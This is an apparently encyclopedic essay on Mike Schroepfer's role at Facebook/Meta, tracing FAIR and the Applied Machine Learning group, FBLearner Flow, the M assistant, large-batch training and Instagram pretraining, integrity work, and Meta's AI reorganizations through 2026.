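Schroepfer stepped down as chief technology officer in 2022 and became Meta's first senior fellow, with AI investments among his responsibilities, according to Stanford HAI's *Mike Schroepfer*. He also founded Gigascale, a firm that invests in climate technology.

In MCJ's podcast interview *Mike Schroepfer* (2025), Schroepfer said he had started the lab, and he gave Zuckerberg "a lot of credit". He traced the decision to the ImageNet result of 2012. He had concluded that further progress would require more data, more computing power and perhaps better algorithms. He could count on the first two because the internet was growing and chips were still improving, but new algorithms were rarer and he could only hope for them.

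This is a more convincing reason for a research lab than the one he gave at the time. In 2013 and 2015 he presented the growth of data as a problem that AI would solve for the news feed, but in 2025 he presented it as the reason AI was bound to improve. He may have believed both from the start, but he gave the second reason after ChatGPT had proved him right. Before ChatGPT, he said, he had spent a lot of time trying to convince people that AI would be important.

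### What he said about the risks of advanced AI

In November 2014, within a year of founding the lab, Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to dinner because he thought Musk's warnings about AI were alarmist. LeCun was there, and the Facebook guests tried and failed to change Musk's mind. Metz does not name Schroepfer among them. In 2017 Zuckerberg publicly called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible".

Schroepfer did not mention any danger from advanced AI in his November 2015 post or in the one he wrote after the NYU symposium. Others at the symposium did discuss risk. *The Future of AI* (Tegmark, 2016) reports that Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, urged developers to agree on best practices to minimize it.

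Schroepfer's later warnings were about people misusing Facebook. In *Facebook's CTO* (Vanian, 2019), he said that optimistic engineers find it hard to assume bad intent but have to do it anyway. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, were not yet a clear problem on the site, but he wanted tools to detect them before the 2020 election. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, had made a similar argument to Metz about advanced AI, saying that researchers should use the calm years to prepare. Schroepfer did not apply his own argument to advanced AI in his interviews with Vanian and Kahn.

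Schroepfer was still hopeful in 2025. He told MCJ that he didn't think people were prepared for how much AI would change things, though he was talking about how fast the technology was improving. When the host of The Full Ratchet brought up fear of AI, Schroepfer replied that "a lot of good" could come of AI and that people should speed up the technologies that would help humanity. He warned in that interview about competition from China but named no danger from AI systems themselves.

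## How FAIR and the applied AI groups worked together

Schroepfer could judge FAIR by its effect on products because other engineers turned its research into working software. From September 2015, most of these engineers belonged to the Applied Machine Learning (AML) group, led by Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. *Inside Facebook's Biggest Artificial Intelligence Project Ever* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Candela thought of AML as FAIR's commercialization arm. By April 2016, FAIR had about 50 researchers and AML had about 100 people.

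Schroepfer told Higginbotham that some of FAIR's research would never reach a product, but that both groups had already paid for themselves. By then Facebook had replaced Microsoft's Bing translation service with its own models. It was also running image recognition on satellite photos to map where people lived and decide where to provide broadband. Automatic captions had increased the time people spent watching videos by 40 percent. These examples support his claim for the two groups together, but don't show how much of the benefit came from FAIR.

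### Who created AML

LeCun told Communications of the ACM that he had pushed for AML because he had seen this kind of relationship work very well at AT&T. Metz and Isaac write in the NZ Herald that Schroepfer built AML as a second organization to apply the lab's technology to things like face recognition, translation and augmented reality. Candela told Higginbotham that he had deliberately structured the group differently from what he knew at Microsoft, where each new algorithm tended to stay within one team.

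These accounts are fairly consistent. LeCun argued for the group, and Schroepfer had the authority to create it because both FAIR and AML reported to him. Candela decided how it would work. Only LeCun claims to have had the idea, but nobody has contradicted him, and his earlier job had given him a good model for it.

### FBLearner Flow

AML's main tool was FBLearner Flow, an internal platform that let engineers across the company train and test models. Facebook began work on it in late 2014, almost a year before forming AML. Facebook's *Introducing FBLearner Flow* explains that in early projects, such as choosing what to show each person, the largest gains in accuracy often came from quick experiments and careful tuning rather than from fundamentally different algorithms. An engineer might need hundreds of attempts to find one improvement.

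That finding was slightly awkward for a company that was also paying for fundamental research, but it explains why so many product teams wanted AML's help. Most of them could improve their results a great deal with existing methods.

An engineer using the platform describes a job as a "workflow" made up of small steps. Facebook's example predicts the species of an iris from the size of its petals and sepals. One step splits the data into training and test sets, the next trains a model on the training set, and another measures how well the model does on the test set. The platform works out which steps have to wait for others and runs the rest at the same time. It also keeps a record of past runs, so an engineer can find a colleague's experiment, change a setting and run it again.

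Fewer than 150 people wrote these workflows, but more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers used them. In April 2016 they started more than 500,000 runs. Later, over a thousand engineers used the platform each month to train more than 600,000 models, according to @Scale's *Machine Learning at Scale*.

Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that a platform like this could serve a whole company. He told Higginbotham that large companies tend to build one and then discover that each application needs something different. FBLearner Flow partly avoided this problem because any engineer could add a new algorithm to it. Its continued growth suggests that product teams found it useful, although the number of trained models doesn't measure their quality.

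### Language Technology and the assistant M

AML also included Language Technology, a team under Alan Packer that worked on translation and speech recognition. In 2015 it supported 493 translation directions, counting English to French and French to English separately, and 330 million people used them, according to Popular Science. The team had to keep up with how people wrote. When it noticed French soccer fans had a new slang word for "wow", it trained its system on their public posts until it could translate the word reliably.

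Meanwhile, FAIR was working on the three-year translation project that it published in 2017. In the lab's own experiments, its network translated nine times as fast as the type then in common use, with similar accuracy. In the live service, which hundreds of millions of people used, Facebook reported that its overall move to neural translation had made translations 11 percent more accurate on average and delivered them 2.5 times as fast.

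M, the digital assistant that Schroepfer wrote about in November 2015, belonged to the Messenger team, not AML. Its software came from Wit.ai, a startup that Facebook had bought that year. M relied on human trainers to book restaurants, buy gifts and arrange travel. Facebook's *Teaching machines to see and understand* (2015) describes how the trainers checked M's suggested replies and then wrote their own, which the software learned from.

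Alex LeBrun, who led the Wit.ai team, told Popular Science that FAIR could try out new work in M as soon as it had something to test, because human supervision made this "really risk-free". In an early case, Facebook added FAIR's memory networks to M, which then learned to first ask anyone ordering flowers about the budget and the delivery address. This was useful, but a programmer could have coded those two questions by hand in a few minutes, so the more important question was whether M could learn thousands of such routines without help.

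M probably never handled most requests on its own. Schroepfer had written that it would have to do so before Facebook could offer it to billions of people. The full version reached only about 2,000 people in California, according to ITPro's *Facebook bins M, its AI-powered virtual assistant*. In April 2017 Facebook gave the public a much simpler version that suggested stickers, polls and the like during conversations. CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018) reports that M suggested dinner plans to a reporter and her friend while they were discussing a novel about bloodless corpses.

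Facebook closed the full assistant on January 19, 2018. The company said it had learned a lot about what people expected of an assistant and would use this in other projects. The human trainers had made M a safe place to test research, but also made it expensive to expand.

### From one-hour training to billions of photos

The best-documented case of FAIR's research helping an applied project began with a paper on training networks faster. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) cut the training time of a standard image-recognition network on ImageNet from 29 hours to one hour by using 256 graphics processors (GPUs) instead of eight.

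Adding processors alone doesn't work. After each batch of images, training moves a network's weights a small step in the direction that reduces its errors, and the learning rate sets the size of that step. With more processors, the network can handle a much larger batch in the same time, but it then takes fewer steps in each pass through the data. If the steps stay the same size, the weights don't move far enough.

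The fix is to take longer steps. Call the weights *w*, the learning rate *η*, and the average gradient for a batch *g*. (The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the network subtracts it.) After *k* small batches, the weights are roughly

*w* − *η*(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ)

If the network instead combines those images into one large batch and takes a single step with learning rate *η*′, it averages the gradients and ends up at

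*w* − *η*′(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ)/*k*

The two results match when *η*′ = *kη*. This is the linear scaling rule, in which the learning rate grows by the same factor as the batch size. Goyal and colleagues made the batch 32 times as large, from 256 images to 8,192, so they raised the learning rate from 0.1 to 3.2.

The argument assumes that the gradients would hardly change during the *k* small steps. This is clearly false at the start of training, when the weights are changing quickly. The researchers therefore began at 0.1 and raised the rate gradually to 3.2 over the first five passes through the data, which they called warmup. The results show how much each part of the method mattered:

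| Images per batch | Learning rate | Error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 3.2, no warmup | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2, gradual warmup | 23.74% |

Alex Krizhevsky, one of Hinton's two students in the 2012 contest, had already used the rule, but his network's error rate rose by one percentage point at 1,024 images per batch. FAIR made the rule work for much larger batches and found that the error rate began to rise above about 8,000 images.

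Facebook could now train on far more pictures than ImageNet's 1.28 million. Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, used up to 3.5 billion public Instagram photos. Nobody had to label them, because the network learned to predict the hashtags users had added. The researchers merged hashtags that meant the same thing, such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos, which left about 17,000.

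They used FAIR's scaling rule and warmup with 8,064 images per batch on 336 GPUs. One of their larger networks took about 22 days to train on the full set. On a single machine with eight GPUs, the same run would have taken roughly two and a half years.

Hashtags are unreliable labels, but when the researchers replaced a tenth of them with random ones, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. After further training on ImageNet, their best network correctly identified the main object with its first prediction 85.4 percent of the time, a record. Networks of the same design trained only on ImageNet leveled off at about 79.6 percent.

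Schroepfer presented the work at Facebook's F8 conference in May 2018. He told the audience that Facebook had used 3.5 billion photos and got state-of-the-art results on ImageNet (Vanian, 2018, *Facebook Used 3.5 Billion Instagram Photos to Improve Its Artificial Intelligence*). The network that scored 85.4 percent learned from a smaller set of about 940 million photos, with roughly 1,500 hashtags chosen to match ImageNet's categories. Facebook's *Day Two F8 Developer News Roundup* (2018) makes this clear, though people have often paired the 85.4 percent score with the 3.5 billion photos. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that choosing the right hashtags may matter at least as much as adding more photos.

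The method seemed to make networks better at recognizing what was in a picture but possibly worse at locating it. Outside scientists could not repeat the experiment because Facebook did not release the list of photos.

Facebook later described the project as a partnership in which AML built on FAIR's faster training. That is broadly right, but the two groups were less separate than it suggests. Ross Girshick and Kaiming He, who had worked on FAIR's prize-winning object-detection system, co-wrote both papers. Two of the people who had developed FAIR's method were on the project, so AML did not have to work it out from a publication.

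Schroepfer said at F8 that the improvements were already in Facebook's products. Manohar Paluri, who ran applied computer vision, said in Popular Science's *Facebook used billions of hashtagged Instagram photos to train its AI* that the new system was helping to flag photos that broke Facebook's rules, and that he had seen a "significant improvement in accuracy".

### The turn to integrity work

By then, finding harmful content had been AML's biggest job for about a year. Metz and Isaac trace the change to the attacks in Paris in November 2015, when Islamist militants killed 130 people. Zuckerberg asked AML what it could do about terrorism on Facebook, according to an anonymous source with knowledge of the company. The team used technology from FAIR to build a tool that picked out posts mentioning the Islamic State or al-Qaida and flagged the ones most likely to break the rules. People then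 reviewed the flagged posts.

After the American election of November 2016, critics blamed Facebook for spreading misinformation. Early in 2017 the company began moving engineers to work on automatically detecting unwanted content, from nudity to fake accounts. It called this "integrity" work and created dozens of jobs for it. By mid-2017 integrity work took up more of AML's effort than any other task. Schroepfer said it was "the clear No. 1 priority" for the teams working on understanding content.

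The results depended heavily on the kind of content. In 2019 Schroepfer said that Facebook automatically removed 96 percent of nudity but caught only 51 percent of hate speech, a figure the company later raised to 65 percent. Hate speech is harder to detect because its meaning depends on context and changes from one language to another.

New kinds of content were even harder to detect. In March 2019 Facebook's software failed to flag a gunman's live video of his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Schroepfer explained that engineers had trained the software on existing violent images, such as people kicking cats or cars hitting pedestrians, and that none looked much like this video, which the gunman had filmed from his own point of view. More data of the same kind would not have helped much. The failure was a practical reason for FAIR's long-term work on systems that can learn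 from fewer examples, although that work had no prospect of producing a solution quickly.

### The 2018 reorganization

AML had meanwhile drifted away from FAIR. LeCun told Communications of the ACM that AML had become "a victim of its own success". So many teams wanted its platforms that AML spent its time serving them and worked less with the researchers whose work it was supposed to develop. Much of its staff had to work closely with the engineers who ran Facebook's servers to keep translation and ranking fast enough.

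In January 2018 Facebook put both groups under Jérôme Pesenti, a former chief technology officer of IBM's Big Data group. LeCun and Candela reported to Pesenti, and Pesenti reported to Schroepfer. LeCun told Quartz that Facebook needed someone to oversee all of its AI, from research to products. FAIR and AML had both reported to the chief technology officer, he said, "who no longer has the bandwidth to take care of that".

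LeCun gave up the daily running of FAIR in this change, so he had some reason to describe it favorably. But he had helped search for Pesenti, he kept control of the lab's research direction as chief AI scientist, and he said he was "quite happy" to stop managing more than a hundred researchers. LeCun's explanation is also believable given Schroepfer's situation. AI had spread to most of Facebook's products, and integrity work was growing. That April, Schroepfer spent more than four hours answering a British parliamentary committee's questions about Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had harvested millions of users' data.

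The reorganization also dealt with the cause of the drift. AML's infrastructure engineers moved to the company's main infrastructure division, and the people who remained were to work more closely with FAIR on long-term projects. Product teams took over much of the routine machine learning.

By 2020 Pesenti's organization had a fundamental research team, FAIR, and an applied research team. Others worked on PyTorch or directly with product groups. Pesenti told Turck, in *Facebook as an AI company*, that more machine-learning engineers worked outside his organization than in it, but that most of the company's AI research happened inside. His example was XLM-R, a language model trained on about a hundred languages at once, which engineers could build on to detect hate speech or bullying. The arrangement seems to have worked reasonably well, at least for Facebook's most urgent problems.

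### After Schroepfer

Meta undid much of this arrangement soon after Schroepfer stepped down as chief technology officer in 2022. That June, it moved FAIR into its virtual-reality division and returned responsibility for many AI systems to the product groups. Pesenti left the company. In February 2023, when FAIR published its first Llama model, Zuckerberg announced a separate product group for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images.

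LeCun has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. In The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he complains that his colleagues had plenty of new ideas that the product teams should have used, but that those teams chose what was safe and proven. AML was supposed to prevent this problem. LeCun was leaving when he made this complaint, and the product teams might disagree with his account.

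The generative AI group's Llama 4 model, released in April 2025, disappointed users. LeCun later admitted that the team had "fudged" the published results "a little bit" by using different versions of the model for different tests. He said Zuckerberg was very upset, lost confidence in the group, and sidelined all of it.

In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. By August the division had four parts, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). Wang led TBD Lab, which builds large language models. FAIR continued fundamental research, Nat Friedman ran products and applied research, and Aparna Ramani ran infrastructure. Friedman's group is the closest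 thing to a successor to AML.

Meta also hired aggressively from outside. In October 2025 Andrew Tulloch, who co-wrote FAIR's 2017 paper on fast training, left the startup Thinking Machines Lab to return to Meta, reportedly for $1.5 billion over six years. That same month Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. The cuts affected infrastructure teams as well as FAIR, though some reports describe them only as FAIR cuts.

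*The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025) explains that LeCun had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, until the reorganization placed him under Wang. LeCun called Wang inexperienced in research. He also disagreed with the division's direction, because he considers large language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He announced his departure in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), which raised $1 billion. Its founding team came almost entirely from Meta's research organization, and its chief executive is Alex LeBrun, who had led the team behind M.

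In late 2026 FAIR is still Meta's group for fundamental research, but it no longer has a dedicated partner like AML, and Meta's main AI effort is elsewhere in the division. Muse Spark, the model Meta Superintelligence Labs released in April, now runs the company's assistant on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.
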